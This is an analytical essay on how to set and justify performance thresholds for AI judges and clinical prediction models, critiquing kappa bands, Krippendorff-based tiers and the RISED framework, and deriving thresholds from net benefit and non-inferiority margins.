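Vanbelle and colleagues interpret kappa as a measure of how well raters can tell cases apart within a given population. This is harder when nearly all cases are alike, which is a fair reason for kappa to fall when bad outputs are rare and most of the judge's flags are wrong. But the same interpretation counts against using fixed bands. If kappa describes the judge and the test set together, a developer can't establish that a judge is "substantial" on one set of outputs and apply that label to another.

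The label "moderate" also doesn't show whether the judge's overall failure rate is too high or too low, or by how much, and that error may matter most. Suppose a hospital will accept a chatbot if at most 10% of its answers are bad. The chatbot's true rate is 5%, so it should pass, but the judge reports 14% and the hospital rejects it.

A "substantial" kappa also doesn't mean that the measured failure rate is right. On the balanced set, the judge's verdicts give a failure rate of 50%, which is correct only because its 50 false alarms cancel its 50 misses. A different judge that flagged all 500 bad outputs and 100 of the good ones would also be right 900 times and have a kappa of 0.80, but its verdicts would give a failure rate of 60%.

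Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this. If p is the true share of bad outputs, the judge will report a share of

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.80, or 5%, as it should be. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

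The correction needs good estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, especially specificity when bad outputs are rare. If people labelled 200 outputs as good and the judge passed 180 of them, the 95% interval for specificity runs from about 0.86 to 0.94. With a reported rate of 14%, the corrected rate could be anything from zero to almost 10%. With 2,000 good outputs and the same specificity, it would lie between about 3% and 7%, before allowing for uncertainty about sensitivity and the reported rate.

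The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new outputs as on the labelled ones. This too is an assumption about transfer, and the medical concepts Li and colleagues describe show how it can fail. It is still weaker than the assumption the bands require, because it allows prevalence to change. Developers can add extra bad outputs to the labelled sample to measure sensitivity well, as long as these resemble the bad outputs that occur in use.

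Developers who want a summary of agreement can use one described by Vanbelle and colleagues, which treats the two categories separately. Agreement on bad outputs is twice the number that both raters call bad, divided by the sum of the numbers each rater calls bad. When 5% of outputs are bad, this is 2 × 45 / (50 + 140), or 0.47. The corresponding figure for good outputs is 0.94, so a reader can see that the raters agree much less on bad outputs. On the balanced set, both figures are 0.90.

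### The bands in recent papers

Researchers still use the bands to argue that AI judges are reliable. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges can recognise unsafe replies to people with symptoms of psychosis. They wrote 16 messages based on published case descriptions, collected replies from four chatbots, and had two people answer seven yes/no questions about each reply, such as whether it validated a delusion or failed to suggest professional help. The two people then settled their disagreements, and three AI judges answered the same questions.

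Reese and colleagues cite the bands as the conventional interpretation of kappa. Kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini and 0.68 for Qwen, which they call substantial, and 0.56 for Kimi, which they call moderate. They conclude that AI judges could be a viable way to assess such replies at scale. However, they apply the boundaries inconsistently, describing the agreement of 0.80 between the two people as "almost perfect" in one passage and "substantial" in another.

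The overall kappas also combine questions of very different difficulty. When the three judges voted, their kappa with the human consensus was 0.97 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it encouraged or embellished the delusion. The second question covers the worst reply Reese and colleagues quote, in which a chatbot advised a user who felt under attack to create a protective barrier. The low value may partly reflect how common such replies were in the sample, but we can't tell from kappa alone. Either way, a developer who saw only the "substantial" overall figure would not know this question had a problem.

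Li and colleagues also say that the ten kappas in their review range from "moderate" to "strong" under "conventional benchmarks", although Landis and Koch do not use the word "strong". Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026) write that a kappa of 0.85 in a human check confirms the quality of the labels in *LAMUS*, a collection of court opinions in which a language model labelled the sentences.

Do and colleagues ran into the opposite problem, since their judges had high raw agreement with people and kappas near zero. One of their questions was whether a coding agent had made unnecessary changes to its environment, for instance by installing software that the task didn't require. They compared three judges with the majority view of the three annotators on 200 runs:

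| Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa | Runs the judge flagged (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | −0.01 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | −0.01 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74% | −0.01 | 51 |

They correctly attribute the low kappas mainly to the rarity of violations, which makes chance agreement very high. If both columns cover the same 200 runs, their figures also imply that the annotators flagged only one run and that none of the judges flagged it. For Gemini, this means 14 false alarms and one miss, which leaves 185 agreements in 200 runs, or 0.925. Chance agreement is (1/200 × 14/200) + (199/200 × 186/200), or 0.9257, so kappa is (0.925 − 0.9257) / (1 − 0.9257), or about −0.01.

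On this reading, the 98% is no evidence that Claude can detect violations, because a judge that never flagged anything would have scored 99.5%. The kappa of −0.01 is only weak evidence that it can't, because it depends on one violation. Gemini flagged 7% of runs where people flagged 0.5%, the same kind of inflation as in the worked example. Do and colleagues chose Gemini as their main judge because it had the highest average agreement across four questions. Their published rates for this kind of violation, which reach 53% for one agent on one group of tasks, therefore depend on a judge whose ability to spot such violations is almost untested.

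Rare violations can't explain every poor result in the comparison. DeepSeek and the annotators agreed in only 48% of runs on whether an agent had wasted computing resources. If such violations were rare, DeepSeek must have wrongly flagged about half of the runs.

Kappa was more informative on whether an agent had read the files it needed and no others. The Gemini judge had a raw agreement of 96.5% and a kappa of 0.85, while the Claude judge had 85% and 0.08. Do and colleagues compared both judges with the same human labels on the same runs, so a difference in prevalence can't explain the gap. Kappa is useful for this sort of comparison, which requires no bands.

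### Caban's replacement for the bands

Caban calls the use of Landis and Koch's scale for AI judges a "category error", on the grounds that it was made for human raters in behavioural science and has no special authority in AI evaluation. Caban proposes minimum values of Krippendorff's alpha that rise with the stakes:

- 0.67 for exploratory tests of what a system can do
- 0.70 for scoring safety, bias, fairness and risk
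- 0.80 for scores that decide on deployment, compliance or reports to regulators.

The proposal comes with a survey of 55 papers from 2022 to 2026, most of them about evaluating AI agents. Caban found that 26 report no measure of agreement between raters and five more report only raw agreement. Another 11 use a coefficient that does not suit their design, such as one that treats ratings of 1 and 5 on a five-point scale as no further apart than ratings of 4 and 5. Two use a suitable coefficient but give no threshold or rationale for it, and only 11 do everything Caban asks.

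Caban acknowledges that these figures do not show how common the problem is in the field. Caban picked the papers to cover known types of failure, and five of them involve no rating. Caban and three language models classified the papers independently. Agreement (alpha) among the four raters was 0.834 on which coefficient a paper reports, but 0.536 on whether the coefficient suits the design, which is below Caban's own minimum for exploratory work. Caban therefore gives the share of papers with a problem as a range, 61% to 84%, and bases the argument on the 26 papers with no statistic. That seems a sensible way to treat a missed threshold.

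I agree with Caban that the bands should be dropped, but not with the main reason, which is that they come from work with human raters. Kappa works the same way whether people or models supply the labels. The bands are a poor guide to AI judges because they were arbitrary and don't account for prevalence or consequences, and both objections apply equally to human raters. If coming from work with human raters were enough to disqualify a threshold, it would also disqualify Krippendorff's, which he proposed for content analysis.

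Caban's tiers depend heavily on Krippendorff. Caban cites him for the 0.67, which is his minimum for tentative conclusions. The 0.80 matches his minimum for reliable conclusions, but Caban presents it as a new proposal. Caban says early on that a later section derives the tiers, but that section only restates the upper two as proposals, without a calculation or data on what happens at different levels of agreement. Caban is more open about a separate minimum of 0.70 for how well simulated users match real ones, calling it a round-number convention set just above Krippendorff's 0.67.

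The tiers are also less strict than they look. Krippendorff wanted a far higher limit than usual when lives are at stake, but Caban's top tier, which would cover deploying a medical system, only matches Krippendorff's ordinary standard. The tier for safety scoring is in the range where Krippendorff allowed only tentative conclusions, and it is hard to distinguish from the tier below. With 200 outputs, half of them bad, a measured agreement coefficient near 0.68 has a 95% interval of about ±0.10. Narrowing that margin to 0.03, the gap between the two tiers, would take about 2,300 outputs.

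A more serious problem is that the tiers, like the bands, depend on prevalence. The judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity has an alpha of 0.80 when half of the outputs are bad, which qualifies it for decisions on deployment. When 5% are bad, its alpha is about 0.42, too low even for exploratory work. To reach 0.80 on those outputs, it would need a sensitivity and specificity of almost 98%. A developer could therefore meet the top tier by testing the same judge on a balanced set.

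The best defence of the tiers is that they would make people measure agreement. Of the 55 papers, 31 either don't measure it or don't allow for chance when they do. Caban also sensibly recommends defining the task better, rather than changing the threshold, when judges or people can't reach the minimum. In one study that Caban cites, three psychiatrists rated chatbot replies about mental health and their alpha was −0.203, so they agreed less than chance would predict and no threshold would have made their ratings usable.

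The tiers are reasonable defaults for deciding which judges to examine further, provided that developers test the judges on outputs with a realistic share of failures. For accepting or rejecting a system, it would be better to report the judge's sensitivity and specificity and use them to correct the measured failure rate. Caban is right to require a higher threshold when more is at stake, but gives no method for deriving 0.80, rather than 0.75 or 0.95, from the consequences of a wrong deployment.

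## How can a threshold be derived from the consequences of errors?

Decision theory offers a method for systems that make yes/no decisions, and the first step is to find the operating threshold. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to treat a patient whose risk of having a disease is p. Treating someone who has the disease brings a benefit B, and treating someone who doesn't causes a harm C. On average, treatment does more good than harm if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. The two sides are equal when p = C / (C + B). This is the operating threshold, and the doctor should treat only patients whose risk is above it.

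Wynants and colleagues write the formula as

t = C_FP / (C_FP + B_TP),

where t is the operating threshold, C_FP is the cost of a false positive and B_TP is the benefit of a true positive. They apply it to ADNEX, the model for ovarian tumours, and measure costs by the percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness. Their estimates are 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a detected one, 5 for unneeded surgery on a benign tumour, and 0 for a woman correctly left alone. Detecting a cancer therefore brings a benefit of 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

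The table shows the results at other thresholds. The sensitivities and specificities come from Wynants and colleagues, and the counts apply them to 1,000 women, 41% of whom have cancer, as in their data. The last column adds 0.80 for each missed cancer and 0.05 for each unneeded operation.

| Operating threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cancers | Unneeded operations | Women who die or fall severely ill because of errors |
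|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.98 | 0.61 | 8 | 230 | 18 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.70 | 12 | 177 | 18 |
| 20% | 0.93 | 0.80 | 29 | 118 | 29 |
| 31% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 49 | 89 | 44 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.90 | 98 | 59 | 81 |

Thresholds of 6% and 10% do about equally well, so the estimates of harm from each error don't have to be exact. But the 31% threshold, which minimises the number of misclassifications, more than doubles the harm. Operating on all 1,000 women would result in 590 unneeded operations and harm about 30 women, so using the model at 31% is worse than operating on everyone.

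The formula requires a model with calibrated probabilities. The harm from each kind of error also depends on the setting. Wynants and colleagues note that false positives do more harm where waiting lists are long, because they delay care for patients who need it, and that a scan justifies a lower threshold than surgery does.

The benefit of finding a case also depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a stroke or serious bleeding in 1% of patients. If these side effects are as bad as a heart attack, the drug is worth taking only when a patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%, the level at which it prevents as many events as it causes. If the drug instead lowered the risk by a fifth,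 it would be worth taking above 5%.

### Net benefit

The same weights make it possible to score a whole system. Net benefit is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives weighted by their relative harm, per person assessed:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w.

The weight w is the harm of a false positive divided by the benefit of a true positive (C_FP / B_TP), which equals t / (1 − t) at threshold t. For the ovarian tumours, w is 5/80, so the benefit of detecting one cancer equals the harm of 16 unneeded operations.

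Vickers and colleagues illustrate net benefit with men who have a raised level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. Doctors usually offer all of them a biopsy, but only 10% have the high-grade cancer that benefits from early treatment. A hypothetical second test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%, so among 1,000 men it finds 40 of the 100 cancers and gives 90 false positives. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10%, so w is 1/9. For this doctor, using the test is equivalent to finding 40 − 90/9 = 30 cancers with no unnecessary biopsies, a net benefit of 0.03 per man. Biopsying everyone has a net benefit of zero, because 100 − 900/9 = 0.

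A doctor who would do 20 biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 5% and a w of 1/19. At that threshold, the test is worth about 35 cancers per 1,000 men, but biopsying everyone is worth about 53. A decision curve plots these values across a range of thresholds, with one line for each policy. In this example, the test is better than both biopsying everyone and biopsying no one at thresholds between about 7% and 31%.

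The threshold has to be chosen before reading a decision curve, because it expresses how bad each error is. People sometimes use the curve to choose the threshold at which their model looks best, which Vickers and colleagues call a fundamental misunderstanding. They stop their own curve at 20% because they think it unreasonable to require a higher risk than that before doing a biopsy.

Net benefit can also reveal inaccurate risk estimates that AUC does not detect. If a programming error divided every predicted risk by ten, the ranking of patients and the AUC would stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and would probably decline a biopsy. Vickers and colleagues cite a real prostate model that had a lower net benefit than biopsying all the men because it underestimated their risk. A hospital that required only a minimum AUC could have approved that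 model.

### From net benefit to an acceptance threshold

A system is worth using only if it does better than the best policy available without it. The simplest such policies are to flag everyone and to flag no one. Comparing a system with these two policies gives the minimum sensitivity it needs at any given specificity.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a condition and a system has a specificity of 80%. Compared with flagging everyone, the system avoids 720 of the 900 false alarms but misses some cases. If finding one case is worth accepting 19 false alarms, avoiding 720 false alarms is worth 720/19, or about 38 cases. The system can miss up to about 38 of the 100 cases and still be better than flagging everyone, so its sensitivity must exceed about 62%. If finding one case is worth accepting 49 false alarms, avoiding 720 is worth only about 15 cases, and the sensitivity must exceed about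 85%.

In general, the system beats flagging everyone if

sensitivity > 1 − specificity × w × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence,

and it beats flagging no one if

sensitivity > (1 − specificity) × w × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence.

| False alarms that one found case is worth | Best simple policy | Minimum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | flag no one | 90% |
| 5 | flag no one | 36% |
| 9 | both equal | 20% |
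| 19 | flag everyone | 62% |
| 49 | flag everyone | 85% |
| 99 | flag everyone | 93% |

A conventional requirement of 80% sensitivity is too strict when finding a case is worth 19 false alarms, because it would reject a system with 70% sensitivity that does better than flagging everyone. The same requirement is too lax when finding a case is worth 49 false alarms, because it would accept a system with 82% sensitivity that does worse than flagging everyone. On this side of the table, 80% is the right minimum only if finding a case is worth 36 false alarms (720/36 = 20 missed cases). The minimum sensitivity is lowest where the two simple policies are equally good, because neither is then hard to beat.

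The comparison should include current practice if it does better than either simple policy. Suppose doctors already find 70 of the 100 cases, with 90 false alarms. If 19 false alarms offset the benefit of finding one case, the doctors' net benefit is 70 − 90/19, or about 65 cases, compared with 53 for flagging everyone. The new system's 180 false alarms offset about 9.5 cases, so it has to find about 75 cases to match the doctors, which raises the minimum sensitivity from 62% to 75%.

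Running a system also takes time and money. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people one would put through a perfect test to find one case. If the answer is 200, the evaluator subtracts 1/200, or five cases per 1,000 people, from the net benefit. In the example without the doctors, this raises the minimum sensitivity from 62% to 67%.

Required performance can differ widely between uses. In the teaching slides *Target Performance for Early Phase Biomarker Research*, Kerr (2021) asks what could justify a goal such as 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Kerr derives targets for cancer tests by requiring that using the test be better than flagging no one. One test would select women for extra mammograms between their regular ones. Only 0.15% of women develop breast cancer in that interval, but a hypothetical panel is willing to give extra mammograms to 250 women to catch one cancer.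 With a false positive rate of 5%, the test needs a sensitivity of only about 13%.

A second test would screen for ovarian cancer, which about 25 in 100,000 women develop each year, and send those who test positive directly to surgery. If nine unnecessary operations per cancer detected are acceptable, a test with 80% sensitivity can have a false positive rate of at most 0.18%. Adding an ultrasound scan before surgery raises the limit to 7.5% if the two tests' errors are independent, which Kerr calls a big assumption. The conventional goal would have been stricter than necessary for the mammograms, but the 10% false positive rate it allows would have been too high for the ovarian test, even with the scan.

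Kerr also shows how to infer a weight from decisions that doctors already make. Patients with stage 3 colon cancer routinely receive chemotherapy, and without it their risk of recurrence is 30%. If treatment is justified at that risk, it should also be justified for a stage 1 patient whose test result indicates the same risk, so w is at most 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Because 10% of stage 1 patients have a recurrence within a year, when w is 0.43 a test must flag patients who will have a recurrence at least 3.9 times as often as patients who will not. Kerr borrows the judgement about harm from another setting but recalculates the performance required.

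### How much worse is tolerable?

People would sometimes accept a new system that performs slightly worse than current practice if it is cheaper or easier to access. Drug regulators have an established limit for this kind of loss, called a non-inferiority margin. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes one use of the margin as showing that a treatment is not worse than another "by more than a clinically acceptable amount".

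FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) distinguishes two margins. The first, M1, is the existing drug's whole effect compared with a placebo, as estimated from earlier trials. The second, M2, is usually smaller and reflects a clinical judgement about how much of that effect the new drug must preserve. Suppose the existing drug cures 20 more patients per 100 than a placebo, so M1 is 20 percentage points. If doctors want to keep at least half of that effect, M2 is 10 points.

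The new drug passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for its shortfall lies below the margin. An interval from 1 to 13 points would show that the drug has some effect, because it lies below the 20-point margin, but not that the drug preserves enough of the old drug's effect. With an interval from 1 to 7, the new drug would pass on both margins, even though the interval shows that it is worse than the old one.

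The two margins correspond closely to the comparisons above. In the example with the doctors, the best simple policy is worth about 53 cases per 1,000 people, and the doctors' work is worth about 65. If a hospital wanted a cheaper system to preserve half of the doctors' advantage over that policy, the system would have to be worth about 59. With 180 false alarms, it would need a sensitivity of about 68%, between the 62% needed to beat flagging everyone and the 75% needed to match the doctors.

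Nothing in the data determines that the share should be half. When the FDA consulted on a draft of its guidance, EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, objected that M2 is subjective and often poorly understood. It wanted M1 to be enough to show that a drug works. That is fair if the only question is whether the drug has an effect, but a hospital replacing one service with another also needs to know how much benefit its patients would lose.

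A margin can also become outdated. M1 is based on the assumption that the existing drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones, and EMA warns that the margin may no longer be appropriate if the drug works less well. Similarly, scoring within five points of a group of doctors is weak evidence of an AI system's ability if those doctors performed unusually badly. EMA adds that meeting the margin does not guarantee a favourable decision, because regulators also consider safety and trial quality.

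Korevaar and colleagues report that doctors who rule out a blood clot in the lungs without a scan commonly require that no more than 3% of patients with a negative result have a clot in the next three months. This is the failure rate observed after a negative angiogram, an X-ray examination of the blood vessels, so a simpler procedure that meets the limit is as safe as one that doctors already trust.

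### The goals for an AI device

A trial of IDx-DR shows how developers have set performance goals for an AI product. The system uses photographs of the retina to diagnose more than mild retinopathy in people with diabetes, without a specialist. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports on 900 people enrolled at ten primary care sites in the United States. Of the 819 who could be fully analysed, 198 had the condition. The FDA authorised the device partly because of these results.

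| | Value to rule out | Stated goal | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) |

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded goals of 85% and 82.5%. But their statistical test required them to rule out only 75% and 77.5%, and they used the higher pair as the expected performance when calculating the sample size. The interval for sensitivity lies wholly above 75% but contains 85%, so under RISED's rule the system would pass with a threshold of 75%, but the result would be inconclusive with a threshold of 85%.

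The only reason they give for the higher values is that these reflected "anticipated enrollment numbers, and pre-specified regulatory requirements". Enrollment does affect which goals are practical. Their plan called for at least 149 people with the condition, enough for an 85% chance of ruling out a sensitivity of 75% if the true sensitivity was 85%. By the usual formula, ruling out 80% would have taken about 530 people. A lower minimum was therefore convenient, but that doesn't show that a sensitivity of 76% would be good enough for patients.

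At the rate seen in the trial, about 240 of every 1,000 people would have the condition. By a rough calculation, a system that only just met both minimums would miss 60 of them and avoid 589 unneeded referrals, compared with sending everyone to a specialist. Using the system would be better only if finding a case was worth fewer than about ten unneeded referrals. With the performance that Abràmoff and colleagues measured, that limit rises to about 22.

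However, sending everyone to a specialist may be unrealistic. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. If half attended and the examinations were perfect, specialists would find 120 of the 240 cases. A system with a sensitivity of 75% would flag 180, though these patients would still have to see a specialist to benefit. The goals can therefore be defended on the basis of low attendance, but the trial's stated reasons don't include attendance.

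AEYE-DS, a later device, had different goals. Innolitics' summary of FDA record K221183 (2022) lists a sensitivity above 82% and a specificity above 87%, which match neither pair of values in the IDx-DR trial. Both devices are for detecting more than mild retinopathy, so a difference in use can't justify the different goals.

### Uncertain and disputed weights

The most common objection to these calculations is that nobody knows precisely how harmful each kind of error is. Wynants and colleagues agree that reliable data are rare and may not apply in another place or at a later time. They suggest asking for the largest and smallest number of false positives people would reasonably tolerate to find one case, then testing the model across the corresponding range of thresholds. For ovarian surgery, they consider thresholds from 1% to 50%.

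A range of values is often enough for a decision. If people value a found case at anywhere from 19 to 49 false alarms, the minimum sensitivity in the earlier example is between 62% and 85%. A system with 90% sensitivity passes throughout that range, and one with 55% fails. A system with 75% is good enough for some people but not for others. Testing it on more patients won't change that, so Vickers and colleagues would call its benefit unproven or restrict it to settings where people's preferences make it good enough.

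The range of thresholds should also be justified by harm. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* used thresholds from 5% to 20%, partly because these are higher than the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5%. But the formula for deriving a threshold from the consequences of errors does not include the usual rate. If a warning leads only to closer observation, that observation might well be worthwhile for a patient with a 3% risk.

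Uncertainty about a system's performance is a separate problem that more data can reduce. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected benefit even if its advantage is not statistically significant. They compare this to choosing between two bus routes that take 30 and 35 minutes on average. Their argument conflicts with rules that allow an inconclusive verdict, such as RISED's. The bus comparison is persuasive when switching is easy, but switching is harder for a hospital that has installed a system and trained its staff.

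Value-of-information analysis estimates whether collecting more data is worth the effort. Suppose a system is equally likely to find the equivalent of three more cases per 1,000 people than current practice or one fewer. Adopting it gains one case per 1,000 on average. If a hospital could learn which was true before deciding, it would gain three cases half the time and otherwise keep its current practice, for an average gain of 1.5. The information is therefore worth half a case per 1,000 people, or five cases a year in a hospital that assesses 10,000 people annually.

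A real study gives only part of that information. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2025) estimate the value of such a study in *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation*. They simulate many possible truths, draw a study from each, choose the policy that looks best in the combined data, and record how good that policy is under the simulated truth. They applied the method to a model that predicts death soon after a heart attack, using a threshold of 2%. Testing the model on 1,000 American patients had an expected value equivalent to 806 more true positives a year across the country, or 39,500 fewer false positives. Beyond about 4,000 patients, further data added little. The calculation takes the 2% threshold as given, so it can't settle a dispute about how bad each error is.

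Such disputes are common. A patient with young children may want a biopsy at a 3% risk of cancer, while an older patient may refuse one at 15%. Wynants and colleagues add that doctors' judgements tend to differ from patients', and that patients' views ultimately matter more. Showing patients their own risk lets them apply their own operating threshold. But a hospital usually buys one system for all its patients, so it still has to combine their preferences when it sets an acceptance threshold.

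Averaging people's thresholds ignores how much each person has at stake. Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026), in *The continuous net benefit*, describe two equally large groups whose best thresholds for a preventive drug are 10% and 11%. The drug does little good or harm in the first group but can save or endanger lives in the second, which is frail. The ratio of harm to benefit is almost the same, but nearly everything at stake is in the second group, so a single system for both should mainly serve that group. An evaluator therefore needs to know the size of the harms and benefits as well as their ratio.

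People who reject putting deaths, anxiety, money and unequal treatment on one scale can set a separate limit for each, as in the sore-throat study, which capped prescriptions. A large saving then can't compensate for an unacceptable harm. Separate limits still involve a trade-off, however. In the example with 10% prevalence and 80% specificity, anyone who treats 80% as the lowest sensitivity worth having is acting as if a found case were worth 36 false alarms.

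### Metrics without a known link to harm

All of these calculations start from counts of true and false positives. Many metrics in evaluation frameworks include neither, so an evaluator can at most look for a connection between those metrics and these counts.

RISED's cap on decisions that flip when the same facts are recorded differently can be partly connected to the consequences of errors. When a patient's decision flips, one of the two decisions must be wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions flip, which is RISED's limit of 5%, and both ways of recording are equally common. The flips then cause 25 wrong decisions on average. If all the affected patients have the disease, these are 25 missed cases, which are as bad as 475 false alarms when one missed case is as bad as 19 false alarms. If none of them has it, these are 25 false alarms. The same flip rate can therefore be 19 times as harmful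 in one system as in another.

Flips also matter less when patients' true risks are close to the operating threshold, because treating and not treating are then about equally good. This weakens the case for RISED's other cap, which limits decisions that flip when the operating threshold moves slightly, because those decisions matter least if the model's probabilities are accurate.

No similar calculation is available for the consistency of explanations, where RISED's minimum is 80%. A model might correctly give an unusual explanation for a patient with an unusual illness, and a model could give everyone the same explanation while missing most cases. Until someone shows how this metric affects what clinicians do or what happens to patients, evaluators can't use the consequences of errors to justify 80% over 60% or 95%. They would do better to report the consistency score without a pass mark.

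## Can a default tell a good system from a bad one?

Evaluators can check a threshold before they apply it to a real system. They work out what a hypothetical system of known quality would score and see whether the threshold gives the right verdict. An ideal system should pass and a useless one should fail. A system that works equally well for all patient groups should not fail because of random variation between samples.

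Such a check takes minutes and can expose simple mistakes. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes a pilot at a global bank that used AI to draft credit memos. For most metrics, the bank set an outer limit that a system had to meet for any use and a stricter inner limit for use without extra controls. But for irrelevant sentences, the outer limit was 50% and the inner limit was 55%, which is looser. A system with 52% irrelevant sentences would have met the limit for use without extra controls but failed the limit for any use. Ali and colleagues point out the mistake, which did not affect the verdicts because the two models in the pilot scored 23% and 28%.

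Bellibatlu and colleagues do not report what an ideal or a useless model would score on RISED. The figures below for imaginary models are new calculations from RISED's formulas and limits.

### An ideal model and a useless one

Suppose a model gives every patient exactly the right risk, so that 30% of patients with a score of 0.30 have the disease, and the risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The AUC is then 5/6, or 0.83. *Risk prediction for individual patients* (van Dalen, 2026) reports the same value from a simulation of 100,000 people. No model could do better for these patients, because only chance determines which patients with the same risk have the disease.

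RISED measures the percentage of yes/no decisions that flip when the operating threshold moves from 0.50 to other values between 0.10 and 0.90, and allows at most 10%. Moving the threshold to 0.10 flips the decision for the 40% of patients whose risk is between 0.10 and 0.50, so the ideal model fails.

Suppose a model gives everyone a risk of 7.5%, the rate of heart disease in one of RISED's datasets. It can't tell one patient from another. But its AUC is 0.50 in every patient group, so there is no gap between groups. Its decisions never flip, because 7.5% is below every threshold RISED tries and the risk doesn't change when staff record the same facts differently. Of the four main limits that count towards RISED's overall verdict, the model passes three, and it would easily pass the fourth, on computing time.

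A developer could even get the ideal model to pass the threshold test by making it worse, replacing every score below 0.41 with 0.09 and every score above 0.59 with 0.91. A patient with a 40% risk would then be told it was 9%. The table assumes that all patient groups have the same distribution of risk.

| | RISED's limit | Ideal model | Distorted model | Same risk for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
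| AUC | none | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| AUC gap between groups | at most 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decisions that flip when the operating threshold moves | at most 10% | 40% | 9% | 0% |
| Patients within 0.05 of the operating threshold | at most 15% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Calibration error | at most 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

Changing the 10% limit would not solve the problem. A limit of 40% would let the ideal model pass, but the useless model would still pass because it has zero flips, the best possible score. When a model is well calibrated, the flip rate between 0.10 and 0.50 is the share of patients whose risk lies in that range. That share depends on how predictable the disease is in those patients, which a better model would not change.

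Bellibatlu and colleagues ran the threshold test on ten datasets, seven on health and three on credit or income. Nine failed, with flip rates from 19.9% to 88.5%, and the tenth was inconclusive at 9.8%. They attribute the failures largely to weak or missing predictors. That is plausible for some datasets, but an ideal model would also fail wherever many people have intermediate risks. The dataset that came closest to passing concerns diabetes, and the model's inputs include HbA1c, which doctors use to diagnose the disease.

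Starting the sweep at 0.50 also makes little sense for uncommon outcomes. One of the datasets covers hospital stays of patients with diabetes, and moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.10 flips 49.1% of decisions. Zhang and Chu (2026) used the same records in *Same Model, Different People* and found that 11.6% of stays led to readmission within 30 days. They flagged the tenth of stays with the highest predicted risk, as a hospital with limited follow-up places might. Few hospitals would wait for a 50% risk before offering help, so the 49.1% figure is of little use to them.

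The same two imaginary models show weaknesses in other common defaults. When van Dalen assigned people correct risks that followed a bell curve, the AUC was only 0.67, so a hospital that required 0.80 would reject a perfect model. Van Dalen concludes that doctors should judge such risk scores by calibration. But the model that gives everyone a 7.5% risk is perfectly calibrated when 7.5% of people have the disease, so it would pass a limit on calibration error alone.

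Net benefit correctly distinguishes perfect models from uninformative ones. In van Dalen's simulations, every perfect risk score did better than both treating everyone and treating no one. A model that gives every patient the same risk will flag either all of them or none, so it can never beat the better of those two policies.

Bellibatlu and colleagues designed RISED to supplement AUC, and a hospital that also looked at AUC would see that a constant score gets only 0.50. A constant score might also cause a problem within RISED, because one of its limits concerns rank order and a constant has none. But a model could avoid that problem by assigning risks from 7.0% to 8.0% according to the last two digits of the patient's record number. Its rank order would be stable and its explanations identical for everyone. It would still be useless, but none of RISED's eight gates (the checks that a system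 has to pass) requires a model to predict anything.

RISED's 5% limit on decisions that flip when staff record the same facts differently is easier to defend, because an ideal model can meet it. But the result depends partly on the patients. Zhang and Chu point out that a decision can flip only if the score changes by at least its distance from the operating threshold. If a change in recording moves each score up or down by 0.05 at random, and risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 5% of decisions flip, which is exactly the limit. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' simulated dataset, only 3.6% of patients have scores within 0.05 of the threshold, so the same change would flip the decisions for half of them, or about 1.8% of all patients.

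### Gaps between groups that come from chance

RISED calculates the AUC for each patient group and subtracts the lowest from the highest. Even if the true AUC is the same in every group, the estimates will differ by chance, and the result is the largest of those differences.

Suppose each estimate has a standard error of 0.03. That is roughly the precision an evaluator gets from 80 patients with the disease and 320 without it when the AUC is 0.80. For independent estimates that follow a bell curve, the gaps look like this:

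| Groups compared | Expected gap when the true gap is zero | Chance that the gap exceeds 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 24% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 76% |
| 15 | 0.10 | over 99% |

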